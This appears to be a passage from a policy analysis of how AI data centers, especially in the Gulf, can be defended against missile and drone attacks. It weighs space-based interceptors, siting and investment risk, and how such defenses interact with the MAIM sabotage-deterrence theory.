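In *Space-based Missile Defense*, Wright (2026) analyzed a proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton for 1,000 to 2,000 satellites, which the company said would cost $25 billion. Modern solid-fuel missiles burn for about three minutes, and an interceptor has to reach them in that time. Satellites in low orbit constantly move out of position, so only a few of the 2,000 would be close enough to any one launch site. An enemy could overwhelm those few by launching several missiles from the same area at nearly the same time.

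Weight is another problem for Booz Allen's proposal, which calls for satellites of 40 to 80 kg. Wright estimates that the part that hits the missile would weigh about 30 kg without fuel, and it would need a large rocket to leave orbit quickly enough. Wright concludes that satellites this light cannot do what the company promised. Heavier ones might reach their targets, but they would cost more to launch, and salvos would remain a problem.

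None of this would help against drones, which never leave the atmosphere. Golden Dome could include lower layers for cruise missiles and drones, but those would cover limited areas, so somebody would have to rank the sites again. Defenses built to cover the United States would not protect a campus in the Gulf unless Washington also sent weapons there.

### Whether to build within range

Some owners can avoid the problem by building elsewhere. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that data centers are hard to defend because they are large, fixed and full of interdependent systems, and hard to replace because they are expensive to build. He contrasts them with the American B-1 bombers that left Britain in October, since a data center can't be moved away from a threat. He doubts that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle or Google can reasonably assure customers in the Gulf that the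 disruptions won't recur.

Size seems to be the least serious of these problems. In our example, guns with a 4 km reach can cover much of a 6-square-kilometer campus, and the weapons cost a small share of what they protect. A large campus can also lose one building and keep running if its owner designed it to. The fixed location is a much harder problem to solve, because an enemy can attack again after the launchers are empty. Iran, for example, attacked Bahrain repeatedly.

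Soliman is more optimistic, arguing that the war has not changed the Gulf's main advantages of money, cheap energy and location. A request from South Asia takes 25–40 milliseconds to travel to the Gulf and back, compared with 150–200 for the US East Coast. Gulf governments also provide much of the capital, which reduces the risk to American companies. Brookfield, a large investment firm, has confirmed that it will go ahead with a $20 billion data center partnership in Qatar.

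Soliman concludes from the results to 6 May that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible at present". By that date, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, of which 150 missiles and 253 drones hit. These figures support his conclusion for a site that receives an ordinary share of a scattered attack, but they are much weaker evidence for a campus that Iran has singled out. If Iran fired 200 weapons at such a campus and the average rate held, about 11 would hit, and a concentrated attack might have a higher hit rate.

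Besides interceptors, he wants several smaller sites instead of one large cluster, with spare power and cooling and stronger buildings. He describes two options for air defense, weapons dedicated to each cluster or a better national shield, and says the Gulf states can combine them. Our example supports combining them, since the dedicated weapons work well only if national defenses have already thinned out the raid.

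In Foreign Policy's *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (2026), Soliman also argues that the Gulf should follow Kyiv's response to Russian threats. Part of that response, as Harding describes, was to move data to clouds inside and outside Ukraine. This works well for government records, but it does not help the owner of a gigawatt of chips, which have to stay where the power is.

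An article in Just Security criticizes new American rules for encouraging companies to build critical infrastructure "on a geopolitical fault line" and questions whether building there will pay. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States. A six-month delay would make the UAE four months slower. By the article's calculations, that delay, combined with war insurance and a 10 percent rise in construction costs excluding computers, would probably push returns in the UAE below those in the United States.

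That is a stronger objection than the claim that Gulf sites can't be defended, because it applies even if every interceptor hits. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* similarly finds that the attacks ended investors' assumption that the Gulf was an unusually stable place to build. But governments that want AI for national reasons may accept lower returns, as Soliman expects them to, and their taxpayers would then pay for the risk.

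Responsible Statecraft's *Iran has a powerful card up its sleeve* (2026) warns that an all-out Iranian attack on the Gulf's AI infrastructure could have catastrophic long-term economic effects. Rajic's *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (2026) urges policymakers to consider protecting the buildings the internet depends on. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) predicts that data centers will attract more attention from adversaries who want to impose costs on their rivals. If so, location will matter more as the campuses grow.

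### The argument for leaving data centers open to attack

One influential theory depends on data centers being vulnerable. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, argue that states would have strong reasons to sabotage a rival's project to build AI far more capable than people before it succeeds. A state that built such AI first could dominate its rivals, and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone. If every state expects sabotage, none has much to gain from an all-out attempt.

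Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this threat of sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could start with cyberattacks and go as far as physical strikes on data centers. They recommend building data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

For the threat of sabotage to deter a state, a rival has to notice the project, be able to stop it and be willing to take the risk. Working defenses would mainly reduce the rival's ability to stop it. Suppose a state would gain 100 units of advantage by finishing its project and lose 30 if a rival sabotaged it. The state then expects to lose by racing if the chance of successful sabotage is above 77 percent (100 ÷ 130). At 90 percent, it expects to lose 17 units. If defenses cut the chance to 60 percent, it expects to gain 22, and the threat no longer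 deters it.

The defenses in our example would not do that against a major power. They stop ten ballistic missiles arriving together but not twenty, and China has far more missiles than Iran. But they would make a large difference against a weaker state or an armed group with a few dozen slow drones. A country could therefore protect its campuses from that kind of attack without doing much to weaken deterrence between the United States and China.

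Even so, modest defenses could make a crisis between major powers more dangerous. If a few drones of uncertain origin could no longer disable a campus, a rival would have to fire a large missile salvo, which nobody could mistake for an accident. The rival might then decide not to attack, which would weaken the threat of attack as a deterrent, or it might go ahead and start a war where it would otherwise have committed sabotage.

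A much stronger shield would give China reason to fear an American strike. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defenses, partly because each feared that the other might feel safe enough to strike first. If Golden Dome protected American data centers while Chinese ones stayed exposed, only the United States could still threaten its rival's AI project with missiles. China might respond by building more missiles, burying its own data centers, or attacking before the shield was ready.

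Critics question the theory even if data centers are undefended. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds and that states could count on sabotage to work. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on the first condition, that a rival must know how far a project has progressed. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's main reply to critics, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), is that an imperfect deterrent may still be better than the alternatives.

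In the 2026 strikes, small numbers of drones stopped large data centers, which supports the claim that physical sabotage is feasible. But Yandex's recovery suggests that such strikes only delay an owner that has kept copies elsewhere, perhaps by six months or a year. A rival only a few months behind might consider that enough, while one further behind would have to strike repeatedly.

Air defenses also can't stop the earlier steps of sabotage, such as malicious code or an employee who damages the cooling system. A state that surrounded every campus with interceptors would still have reason to fear that its rivals would disable the project from inside.
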